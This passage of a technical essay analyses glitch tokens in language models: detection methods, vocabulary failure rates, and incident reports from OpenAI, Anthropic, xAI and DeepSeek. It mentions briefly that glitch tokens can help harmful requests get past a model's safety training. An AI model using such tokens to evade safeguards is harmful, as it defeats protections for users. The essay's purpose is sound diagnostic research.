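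*C*(*t*) = −Σₛ Σₚ Per(*t*, *s*, *p*)

A token counts as a glitch token if *C* reaches a chosen threshold. Li and colleagues used three tasks: repeating the string, spelling it with hyphens between the letters, and giving its length. With one prompt per task, a token that passes all three scores −3. They set the threshold at −2, so a token that fails even one task counts as a glitch token.

Their prompts included worked examples and supplied the opening words of the answer, such as "Of course! Here is the repeated string:". They ran seven models at temperature zero, repeated each experiment five times, and collected 7,895 glitch tokens from three tokenizers with 182,517 entries in total. Three of the researchers then sorted the wrong answers into five symptoms.

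| Symptom | Model and task | String | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | Llama2-13b-chat, repeating | "wurden" | "werden" |
| Incapability | GPT-4, repeating | an offensive word | a refusal |
| Hallucinatory completion | Llama2-7b-chat, spelling | "atform" | "F-A-R-M-T-B" |
| Question repetition | GPT-3.5-turbo, repeating | "BundleOrNil" | "Of course! Here is the repeated string:" |
| Random characters | Mistral-7b-Instruct, repeating | "}\\" | "^^^^" |

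Random characters were the most common symptom in the repetition task for all seven models, from 30% of failures in Llama2-7b-chat to 80% in GPT-3.5-turbo.

The symptoms describe outputs, and quite different faults probably produced some of the examples. "Wurden" and "werden" are forms of the same German verb, so the model seems to have identified the word but produced the wrong form. GPT-4 most likely refused to repeat the offensive word because of its safety training. Li and colleagues say that a result is valid only if the model has no safety reason to refuse the request, so by their own rule this example should not count.

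### Fragments in DeepSeek's vocabulary

Informal tests from January 2025 show how much a wrong answer can reveal about what a model has learned. The LessWrong post *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* examined two DeepSeek models with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. In the basic test, which Willison (2025) describes in a note with the same title, a system message tells the model to repeat only the requested string, and the user's message supplies the token in quotation marks.

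In many of the failures, the models completed a fragment. They turned "CHANTABILITY" into "MERCHANTABILITY", "reeNode" into "TreeNode", and "eredWriter" into "BufferedWriter", "WriterWriter" or "Writer". The post attributes this to the models having seen these tokens only inside longer strings. These answers, like GPT-3's "Institute" for "InstoreAndOnline", suggest that the models learned something about each token, in this case what usually surrounds it.

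A model may fail to repeat a token that appeared often in its training text. For example, the word "merchantability" appears in the warranty disclaimers of many software licences. If the tokenizer normally splits the capitalised word into "MER" and "CHANTABILITY", the second token would be common in training text, but the model could still fail to repeat it.

The token " Nameeee" is harder to explain. Willison reports that the models mistook it for emoji or a mathematical expression. According to the LessWrong post, DeepSeek's chat interface strips leading spaces, so anyone who tries to reproduce the result there will be testing a different input.

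### Searching by position: GlitchHunter

Testing every token in a vocabulary takes hours, so several groups have looked for shortcuts. Li and colleagues plotted the input embeddings of Llama2-7b-chat in two dimensions and saw that most of its glitch tokens lay close together. Their detector, GlitchHunter, relies on this pattern and works in rounds:

1. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding table. The link between tokens *i* and *j*, at distance *d*, has the weight exp(−max(0, *d* − ρᵢ)/σᵢ), where ρᵢ is the distance from *i* to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore gets a weight of 1. GlitchHunter chooses σᵢ so that the 50 weights add up to log₂ 50, or about 5.6, which evens out the dense and sparse parts of the table.
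2. The Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in networks, divides the tokens into groups with strong links inside each group.
3. GlitchHunter tests a random 5% of the tokens in each group and discards any group in which none of them fails.
4. It rebuilds the graph from the remaining tokens and starts again, stopping when a round discards nothing.

Li and colleagues tested GlitchHunter on eight open models, including two versions each of GPT-2, Llama 2 and ChatGLM. On average, 99.4% of the tokens it reported were glitch tokens (precision), and it found 63.2% of all glitch tokens (recall). Recall ranged from 44.7% to 79.8%. GlitchHunter processed 0.54 million tokens per model, compared with 2.03 million for a full search. Li and colleagues report an average running time of 72 minutes, but their individual times average about 83, which makes the time saving about 77%.

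Two of these results need caution. The published algorithm keeps a group if a single sampled token fails, and it has no final test of each remaining token, so it is hard to see how precision could reach 100% on seven of the eight models. The comparison with random guessing also looks too favourable. A random half of the vocabulary should contain half of the glitch tokens, but Li and colleagues report a recall of 39% for this baseline. Drawing tokens with replacement, so that some came up more than once, would give that figure (1 − *e*^−0.5 ≈ 39%).

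GlitchHunter defines glitch tokens by their behaviour, but it searches for the kind of cluster that the under-training account predicts, since tokens absent from the training data tend to end up with similar embeddings. It misses about a third of glitch tokens, and these might therefore include the best evidence for a different fault. It might also miss them by chance. In a group of 20 tokens, GlitchHunter tests only one, so even if a quarter of the group are glitch tokens, it has a 75% chance of discarding all of them.

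### Searching by internal activity: GlitchProber

*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) examines what a token does inside the model by recording values from two parts of a layer. The attention part determines how much each position in the text draws on earlier positions, and the feed-forward part, or MLP, then transforms the result at each position separately. In Llama-2-7b-chat, both kinds of value were distributed differently for glitch tokens and normal tokens. The difference was largest in the later layers, from layer 19 onwards.

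GlitchProber first asks the model to repeat each token in a random 10% of its vocabulary and labels those tokens as normal or glitchy. It takes their attention and MLP values from selected later layers and uses principal component analysis to compress them into 75 numbers that keep as much of the variation as possible. It then trains a support vector machine on these numbers to learn a boundary between the two groups. GlitchProber runs the model once on each remaining token and classifies the token from the model's internal values. It then gives the flagged tokens the repetition test and reports only those that fail.

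Zhang and colleagues report 100% precision on all five models they tested, but the last step of their method guarantees this however poor the classifier is. When they removed that step, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.81–0.89 to 0.42–0.61. The models' internal values therefore separate glitch tokens from normal ones only roughly. Glitch tokens may have something in common inside the model, but many normal tokens look similar.

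Average recall was 64.5% and varied little between models. Raising the initial sample from 10% to 70% of the vocabulary increased recall for Llama-2-7b-chat only from 69% to 78%. This is surprisingly little, because directly testing 70% of the vocabulary should find about 70% of the glitch tokens without any classifier.

The method is fast because it runs the model once for most tokens, whereas a full repetition test generates about 20 tokens for each one. It took 89 minutes per model on average, compared with 473 for GlitchHunter and 1,610 for an exhaustive search.

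In this comparison, GlitchHunter's average recall was only 27%, less than half the figure in its developers' study. On Llama-2-7b-chat, it found more glitch tokens than in that study, 1,955 instead of about 1,494. But Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425 glitch tokens in that model, while the figures from Li and colleagues imply about 2,300. A detector's recall is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced the full list of glitch tokens.

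### Searching by uncertainty: GlitchMiner

A model that can't identify a token may also be unsure what to write next. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, use this idea to search for tokens that maximise the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities:

*H*(*t*) = −Σᵢ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability that vocabulary entry *i* comes next after a prompt containing *t*. The entropy is 0 if one entry has probability 1, and about 11.8 if all 128,256 entries in Llama 3's vocabulary are equally likely.

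Calculating *H* for every token would take as many queries as testing every token. But once the search has run the model on a token with input embedding *e*, the gradient of *H* gives an estimate for any other token, with embedding *e*′:

*H*(*e*′) ≈ *H*(*e*) + ∇*H*(*e*) · (*e*′ − *e*)

The estimate is reliable only for small steps, so it makes sense to search nearby tokens, run the model on the most promising ones, and continue from there. Entropy only guides this search, and a repetition test still determines whether a token is a glitch token.

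Wu and colleagues tested ten models from five families and report that their detector was more accurate than earlier ones for the same number of queries. They argue that methods based on known patterns in the embeddings or internal values may miss glitch tokens that don't fit those patterns.

The entropy-based search in the preprint *GlitchMiner* (2024) has a similar limitation, because a model can be wrong without being uncertain. If DeepSeek confidently replaces "CHANTABILITY" with "MERCHANTABILITY", the entropy is low and the search is unlikely to select that token. The preprint reports how many glitch tokens the search finds within 1,000 or 2,000 queries but not its recall, so we can't tell how many confident errors it misses.

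| | GlitchHunter | GlitchProber | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about glitch tokens | their embeddings lie close together | they disturb later layers in similar ways | they make the model uncertain |
| Models tested | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Precision | 99.4% | 100%, by design | measured as finds per query budget |
| Recall | 63.2% | 64.5% | not reported |
| Cost | 0.54 million tokens (full search: 2.03 million) | 89 minutes (full search: 1,610) | 1,000 or 2,000 queries |

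All three methods need access to the model's weights or internal values, so none can search a model available only through an interface.

### Failures that need two tokens

These detectors test one token at a time, but some failures depend on a pair. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, uses one byte for an English letter and up to four for other characters. A tokenizer that merges bytes can therefore split a character between two tokens, each holding only part of it. Land and Bartolo trace many of these incomplete tokens to the process that leaves "ot" and "ote" in a vocabulary. Building a character from its bytes takes several merges, and each may leave an incomplete token in the vocabulary.

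For example, the common Japanese character 日 consists of the bytes E6 97 A5, and 時 consists of E6 99 82. Suppose a tokenizer has one token for E6 97 and another for 82. Together, these tokens form 旂, a rare character for a kind of banner. Both tokens may appear many times in the training data with their usual neighbours, so the model could handle each one well despite having almost no training on the pair.

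Jang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, built unlikely pairs of incomplete tokens and found that models often failed to handle them. Failures were much less common when they split the same text into different tokens. The model and the text were the same in both cases, so the combination of tokens must have made the difference. Counting how often each token occurred in training, or testing each token separately, would not have predicted this.

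Most detectors would miss these failures anyway. Land and Bartolo set incomplete tokens aside, and the GlitchMiner preprint filters out tokens that can't be decoded into text. Testing every pair is impractical because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has more than 16 billion ordered pairs. A search could cover only incomplete tokens, but even 1,000 of them would give a million combinations, many of which ordinary text can never produce.

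Incomplete tokens can also cause problems in the output. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) argues that byte-level tokenizers inevitably allow a model to write invalid UTF-8. The invalid bytes might appear to a reader as a strange character, even if the model processes every token in the prompt correctly.

### How much of a vocabulary is defective?

The apparent size of the problem depends heavily on how the fault is defined. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) separates under-trained tokens from anomalous tokens, which come from noisy data, encoding errors or inconsistent preprocessing. A string from a crash log, for example, may be both. Behavioural tests count every token that causes a wrong answer, whichever group it belongs to.

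Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced the broadest such test, GlitchQuiz, in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*. It uses the repetition, spelling and length tasks with a wider variety of prompts. They wanted wider coverage partly because they found that glitch tokens could help harmful requests get past a model's safety training. In the October 2026 *GlitchPatch* study, Tang and colleagues applied the three tasks to every vocabulary entry of ten open models. The repeated string had to match byte for byte, the spelling had to contain every character in order, and the length had to be exact. A token counted as a glitch token if the model failed any task on it.

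By this definition, between 11.86% (Qwen3.8-27B) and 19.50% (Mistral-7B) of the vocabulary is defective, whereas Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1%. Comparing two closely related Llama models shows where the difference comes from.

| Test | Model | Tokens that failed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo's repetition test | Llama 3 8B | 556 | 0.4% |
| GlitchQuiz, repetition only | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11,733 | 9.1% |
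| GlitchQuiz, repetition or spelling | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16,579 | 12.9% |
| GlitchQuiz, any of the three tasks | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22,026 | 17.2% |

The extra tasks nearly double the GlitchQuiz count, but the repetition task alone finds about 21 times as many tokens as Land and Bartolo did. They tested only the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, because when they tested nearly all of OLMo's vocabulary, only 0.4% failed.

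The pass mark is a more likely reason. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 30% and a wrong one 60%. The correct token passes Land and Bartolo's 1% rule but fails GlitchQuiz, because greedy decoding outputs the wrong token. Land and Bartolo test whether the model can produce the token at all, while Tang and colleagues test whether it does so when plainly asked.

The wording of the request also affects how many tokens fail. Zhang and colleagues asked Llama-2-7b-chat to repeat each token without examples, and 20% of the vocabulary failed. Li and colleagues gave the same model worked examples and an opening for its answer, and their figures imply a failure rate of about 7%, though they describe a harder, three-task test. It isn't entirely clear how they compiled their list, because elsewhere they attribute all 7,895 glitch tokens to the repetition task. Still, a large part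 of the 20% probably reflects how the model handles a bare request.

Some tokens on these broader lists are common. Li and colleagues found that their glitch tokens made up, on average, more than 2% of all tokens in three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. For Vicuna-13b, the share in the Alpaca collection was 6.7%, or 324,879 occurrences of roughly 1,560 different tokens, an average of about 200 each. A few very common tokens may account for most of these occurrences, and the collections are not the data used for the model's main training. Still, the model probably had more than minimal training on at least some of these tokens.

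The lists also differ between closely related models. Llama2-7b-chat and Llama2-13b-chat use the same vocabulary, and Li and colleagues describe them as trained on the same data, yet their lists have only 1,070 tokens in common, which the paper reports as a similarity of 34%. The larger model failed on hundreds of tokens that the smaller one handled. If larger models simply learned more from rare tokens, the larger model's list should mostly be a subset of the smaller model's. Either exposure is only part of the explanation, or many tokens are so close to the pass mark that small differences between models determine whether they pass.

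### Is miscounting letters a glitch?

Li and colleagues found that Llama2-7b-chat gave the length of "Bitmap" as seven characters, when it is six. Disagreement about the behavioural definition is clearest over whether this error makes "Bitmap" a glitch token.

A good reason to leave out the length task is that a model could understand and use "Bitmap" perfectly well without knowing its length. The model never receives a token's letters, so it can only know the length if it has learned it indirectly. However, the task may expose gaps in the model's knowledge of a token that simple copying would not.

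Tang and colleagues tested how much their conclusions depend on this choice by repeating their analysis with two narrower definitions. One counts only failures to repeat a token, and the other counts failures to repeat or spell it. Tokens that fail only the length task make up 15% to 29% of the original lists, and removing them did not change the ranking of the study's four repair methods. At least 80% of each vocabulary passes the length task, which suggests to Tang and colleagues that the failures mostly come from particular tokens and not from a general weakness in counting.

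The unchanged ranking supports their comparison of repair methods but doesn't establish how many tokens are defective. With repetition alone, the share is still between 6.8% and 9.6%, depending on the model. The second argument is weaker. A model that could count reliably only up to eight letters would pass most short tokens and fail most long ones. Its failures would be confined to particular tokens, but the cause would be a general weakness in counting.

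If miscounting is mainly a matter of general ability, it should decline more with model size than failures to repeat a token do. The study's counts can be used to check this because they cover two pairs of models with shared vocabularies.

| Model | Fails repetition | Repeats but cannot spell | Fails only length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11,733 | 4,846 | 5,447 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10,049 | 3,439 | 2,390 |
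| Change | −14% | −29% | −56% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 23,464 | 11,688 | 13,135 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21,740 | 7,820 | 6,485 |
| Change | −7% | −33% | −51% |

In both pairs, the larger model has about half as many length-only failures or fewer, while repetition failures hardly decline. Spelling failures decline by an amount between the two. There are only two pairs, and the models in each may differ in more than size. But the pattern is what we would expect if most length-only failures reflect general ability, and it is a good reason to leave them out of an estimate of defective tokens.

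The repetition failures seem more likely to matter to users. Tang and colleagues took 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and used them in questions about named things, exact copying and completing names in code. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. One model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library, but given the single token "fortawesome", it described a game about building forts. Tang and colleagues drew the sample using the three-task definition of a glitch token, so the 70.7% figure does not show which of those three defining tasks best predicts trouble in practice.

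The oracle also has a problem with tokens that encode only part of a character. When a token cannot be decoded into text, GlitchQuiz asks the model to list and count the token's bytes. Few users would ever ask this, and a wrong answer is weak evidence of whether the model can use the token as part of a character.

### Testing failure against known token counts

Plotting failure rates against token counts in a model with public training data could largely settle the dispute. Land and Bartolo already have much of the necessary data for OLMo v1.7, including the counts and the results of their own repetition test. The remaining work is to run the stricter tasks on the same vocabulary, group the tokens by how often they occurred in training, and plot separate failure rates for repetition, spelling and length.

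If low exposure is the main fault, the repetition curve should fall steeply and approach zero once tokens are reasonably common. If it levels off well above zero, the behavioural tests are detecting something other than low exposure. The 16 OLMo tokens that failed Land and Bartolo's test without ranking among the most suspicious 2% would be good ones to examine first, although some may have failed because of the prompts.

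The experiment would also need to distinguish bad tokens from hard questions. One way is to give the model the same string split into smaller tokens. If it still can't count the letters, the original token is probably not the cause. Longer strings may also be harder to count, so comparing tokens of equal length would control for any effect of length.

Finally, the experiment should record how many different tokens appear before and after each token in the training data. A fragment like "CHANTABILITY" might occur a million times and nearly always follow "MER", while another token with the same count might appear in thousands of different contexts. Counts alone would not distinguish the two, even if only the fragment failed.

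## The view that the strange token is a symptom of a fault elsewhere

A strange token can also appear in the answer to an ordinary question, even when nothing is wrong with the token or the model's understanding of it. The software that runs the model may have picked it by mistake, or late training may have taught the model to overuse it. Most of the evidence for this view comes from the companies that run the models, since only they can inspect their servers and training runs. Outsiders could hardly have found the faults described in these companies' incident reports, and they usually can't check the reports.

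### ChatGPT's incoherent answers of February 2024

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to answer ordinary questions with nonsense. Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) describes made-up words and incomplete sentences, which continued into the next day. ITPro's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why* reports that the problem seemed to affect GPT-4 in particular.

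OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the responses to an optimization introduced the same day. It caused a bug in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens, and the model chose "slightly wrong numbers". More technically, inference kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on graphics chips (GPUs), gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations.

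"Slightly wrong numbers" could refer to the token IDs or to the scores used to choose them. If the IDs were slightly off, the output would consist of unrelated words, because neighbouring IDs seldom have related meanings. Alternatively, the kernels may have miscalculated the scores, so that the software drew tokens from the wrong probabilities. Fairly small errors would be enough. Suppose the right token scores 10 and each of 100,000 others scores −5. At *T* = 1, the others together have a 3% chance of selection. If a faulty kernel adds random errors with a standard deviation of 3 to their scores, that chance rises to about 73%. The model then has to choose the next token based on text that includes a wrong one, which makes the output worse.

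On either reading, the embeddings could be sound. The nonsense began after a software change, whereas badly trained embeddings would have caused trouble before it too. The nonsense then stopped after a fix, and OpenAI mentions no retraining.

OpenAI opened the incident in response to reports of odd answers and announced seven minutes later that it had identified the issue. This speed suggests that engineers already suspected the day's deployment. The company did not say how many people the bug affected or why its tests had missed it. One guess is that the tests ran only on GPU configurations where the kernels worked correctly.

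### Anthropic's overlapping bugs of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives far more detail about a similar episode. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In August and September 2025, three bugs in its serving software overlapped.

| Bug | Start | Models | Where | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own service, and a small share of requests through Amazon and Google | fix deployed from 4 September |
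| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own service | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) |
| Faulty selection of top tokens | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and some of Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own service | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus) |

The corrupted output looked most like a token problem. Anthropic had deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers, and a performance optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context. Someone asking a question in English might have seen "สวัสดี", a Thai greeting, in the middle of the answer. Others got Chinese characters or obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic does not explain how the optimization distorted the probabilities. But the problem ended when Anthropic rolled back the change, and a multilingual model is unlikely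 to be under-trained on a common greeting.

The bug in token selection is better documented. Claude uses top-p sampling, which chooses from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.99. Anthropic used an operation called approximate top-k to find these tokens quickly across many chips. This operation can make mistakes among the least probable tokens, which should hardly affect the text. However, a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the TPU, sometimes made the operation return completely wrong results and drop the most probable token.

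If the software drops the most likely token, which has probability *p*_max, and rescales the rest to add up to 1, every remaining token becomes 1/(1 − *p*_max) times as likely. When *p*_max is 98%, each becomes 50 times as likely. The bug would therefore do the most damage where one token had a very high probability, for example at a closing bracket in a line of code.

An earlier workaround had hidden this bug. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and added the workaround. Engineers later traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision. The models calculate probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler can run some steps in a more precise 32-bit format, so two steps could identify different tokens as the most probable. For example, a probability of 0.3015 rounds to about 0.3008 in the 16-bit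 format. If one step finds a maximum of 0.3015 and the next looks for a 16-bit value at least that high, it won't find the most probable token.

In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch. The company also removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding the compiler bug, which now began to affect users.

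Several things delayed the diagnosis. The company's evaluations did not detect the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A test that grades only the final answer would give full credit to a solution with one Thai word in the middle. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three bugs also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause.

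The routing error, which sent short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long texts, made the reports even more confusing. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a hundred independent test prompts would have had a 45% chance of missing it. A routine change on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Routing was also "sticky", meaning a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had repeated trouble while others saw none.

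User reports, not internal tests, led Anthropic to investigate. The first reports, in early August, looked like ordinary variation in feedback, but by the end of the month there were too many to dismiss. The compiler bug was still hard to catch because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Engineers eventually wrote a short program that reproduced the fault in the top-k operation but gave correct results on CPUs.

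This is the strongest evidence for a serving fault in these cases, because it isolates the error from the rest of the model. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and found that complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with it. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the code there as a precaution. It then replaced approximate top-k with the exact operation and added checks for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

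### Grok's unexplained nonsense

In August 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok also produced strings of unrelated words. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) dates the first reports to 19 August and links them to a version called Grok Lite. One user who asked for a PDF received several paragraphs beginning "match it without and your they and two for planets". No similar reports came from Grok accounts on the social network X. According to TecnoAndroid's *Grok impazzisce sul web*, the mobile apps also seemed unaffected, and the reports stopped by that Friday. TechCrunch journalists tried to reproduce the problem and could not.

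The only explanation on record for the nonsense is a "rare temporary generation glitch". The American Bazaar presents this as a company statement, but Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* points out that it came from Grok's own account, in reply to a complaint. The article also warns against asking a chatbot why it is malfunctioning. A language model can write a plausible explanation without any information about its servers. TecnoAndroid notes that xAI has not said which component failed or how many users were affected.

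The wording of the answers is weak evidence about the cause. Most of the words are ordinary English, whereas a very high temperature would make all vocabulary entries almost equally likely and fill the text with fragments and foreign characters. Grok's output looks more like that of a model that still gives common words high probability but no longer uses the context properly. A serving fault could cause this by corrupting the final vector *h*. The short duration and the dependence on the website also suggest a serving fault. But Grok Lite may have been a separate model with its own weights, in which case a bad model release, later withdrawn, would look the same from outside.

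### How "goblin" spread through GPT-5

Post-training, the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text, can make a model use an odd word even when the software is working correctly. The best-documented example is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which investigates why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, so the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of creatures asked it to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. This did not seem alarming at the time, because the habit had not lowered any evaluation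 score and a single "little goblin" in an answer did no harm.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt told the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality. If the model had picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions would probably have been spread more evenly.

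The system prompt accounted for part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified the habit. In reinforcement learning, a reward signal scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

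Comparing answers to the same task rules out the topic as an explanation for the higher scores. It doesn't show that the reward favoured the words themselves, because an answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout, and OpenAI wanted to reward playfulness. The model could learn to use the word in either case. The 76.2% figure measures how often the reward favoured creature words, but not how strongly.

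OpenAI applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions also rose without it, by nearly the same relative proportion. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Treat "goblin" as a single token *i*, and let *A* be the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the average. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, writing the token after the final vector *h* changes its output embedding as follows:

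*uᵢ* ← *uᵢ* + η*A*(1 − *pᵢ*)*h*

In another context, with final vector *h*′, the token's score then rises by

Δ*z* = η*A*(1 − *pᵢ*) *h* · *h*′

If the Nerdy prompt changes the final vector only a little, *h* and *h*′ are similar, and the score rises by about the same amount with or without the prompt. An increase of Δ*z* in a rare word's score multiplies its probability by roughly *e*^Δ*z*, whatever the probability was before. With Δ*z* = 1, "goblin" might go from 100 to 272 uses per million tokens under the Nerdy prompt, and from 1 to 2.7 without it. Real training changes every layer, and OpenAI has not published its algorithm, so the calculation shows only that equal relative growth is a natural result of sharing one set of weights.

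The habit could also spread through the training data. OpenAI reuses some of the answers that models write during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. When rewarded answers that mentioned goblins became examples, the next round of answers was more likely to mention goblins too. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many such examples. It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

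OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the problem persisted. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. When employees noticed this while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt to suppress mentions of the creatures. It also published a command that lets users run Codex without the instruction.

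In GPT-5.4, the Nerdy prompt was the main trigger, so retiring it greatly reduced the failure. In GPT-5.5, the fault was in the weights and could appear without that prompt. OpenAI did not report training two otherwise identical models with and without the reward, which would have been the most direct test of its explanation. Still, the failure's concentration in one personality, the audit and the contents of the fine-tuning data all support that explanation. None of this is evidence that the models had trouble with the token, since they used "goblin" as an English word but far too often.

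### DeepSeek's stray "极"

The cause is much less certain for DeepSeek-V3.1, which DeepSeek released on 21 August 2025. Users found that it inserted the character "极", meaning "extreme", where it made no sense. *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a user's report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, says that the character often appeared in file paths and broke them. The user saw this when the model edited an existing file to add a function.

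DeepSeek has confirmed only part of this. Its 22 September announcement of the V3.1-Terminus update (DeepSeek, 2025) promised fewer mix-ups between Chinese and English and "no more random chars", but did not name the character or give a cause. The Cursor user says that Terminus fixed the bug, while TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V3.1-Terminus model with improved stability* (2025) reports only a reduction in rare character errors.

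The rest is conjecture. BestHub's *Why DeepSeek V3.1 Keeps Spitting the ‘Extreme’ Token*, which collects claims from other sites, reports that the AI researcher Huang Zhewei compared the failure to a pattern in earlier models such as R1-0528. This may be a useful lead, but it doesn't identify the fault, because the earlier pattern is also unexplained. BestHub also describes a workaround, which is to forbid a certain pattern of tokens in the prompt, and says it is needed only on outside platforms that call DeepSeek's model. If that is right, the text these platforms add to a request may be part of the trigger.

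A bad embedding is an unlikely explanation. "极" is a common character, and a Chinese company's model must have seen it very often. The model also produces this character where it doesn't belong, whereas *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* describes models misreading " Nameeee" when a user supplied it. BestHub also lists the traditional form, "極", which has its own vocabulary entry (16,411). If both forms did appear out of place, two separate entries with the same meaning would have had to go wrong at once. It is more likely that something made the model favour the meaning they share.

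That could have happened in post-training, for example if the sample answers contained the character. The repair is consistent with this, because Terminus came with new weights that anyone could download. But the update also changed the model's performance as a coding and search agent, so it is unclear which change removed the character. The weights of V3.1 are public too, so outsiders could run them with different serving software. If the character still appeared in the same editing tasks, DeepSeek's servers could not fully explain it.

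### Telling these faults from a bad embedding

The cases suggest several observations that can help to locate a fault before anyone looks inside the model.

| Observation | Bad embedding | Serving fault | Post-training habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that fail | those containing the token | unrelated prompts | prompts that invite a certain style or task |
| Same weights on other hardware | still fail | often work | still fail |
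| Start of the trouble | a new model | a software deployment | a new model |
| Effect of the route (website, app or outside platform) | little | often large | little, unless the system prompt differs |
| Effect of a persona | little | little | sometimes large |
| Request to repeat the token | fails | usually succeeds | succeeds |

The hardware test is the most informative because it can keep the weights and prompt the same and change only the hardware. It needs repeated runs, since small numerical differences can make even identical requests produce different outputs. Outsiders can rarely run it when the weights are secret.

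The date a strange output starts or stops is not, by itself, reliable evidence of a fault elsewhere. Companies replace models without notice, so a sudden change may come from new weights as easily as from new software. For example, ChatGPT's answer to " Smartstocks" changed within a couple of weeks, even though the string is a glitch token. A date is good evidence when it matches a known deployment and the problem ends with a rollback, as happened with Claude's corrupted output.

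The route to the model can also mislead. A failure that occurs through one route but not another may come from a change to the text before it reaches the model. DeepSeek's chat interface, for example, removes the leading space from " Nameeee". Comparing the token IDs at the model's input would show whether this had happened. A persona is useful evidence when it makes a large difference to the output, but finding the same output without the persona proves little. Someone who studied only GPT-5.5 would have found goblins without the Nerdy prompt and might have ruled out the reward that started them.

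If a model fails on unrelated inputs, that is strong evidence that a bad input embedding isn't the cause, but the inputs must really be unrelated. The prompts that made GPT-3 output " newcom" looked unrelated, but they all contained an anomalous string.

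## Whether the failure can be reproduced

Testers can only compare hardware, as described above, if they can repeat the failure. A bad embedding should cause the failure on every machine, while a serving fault should cause it only on some, so reproducing the failure is the first test that can distinguish these explanations. This is harder than it seems because a working model on working hardware can also give different answers to the same prompt, even with greedy decoding.

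### Why identical prompts give different answers

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a format keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding a second 4 does the same. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Every score in a language model comes from many long sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the score's last digits.

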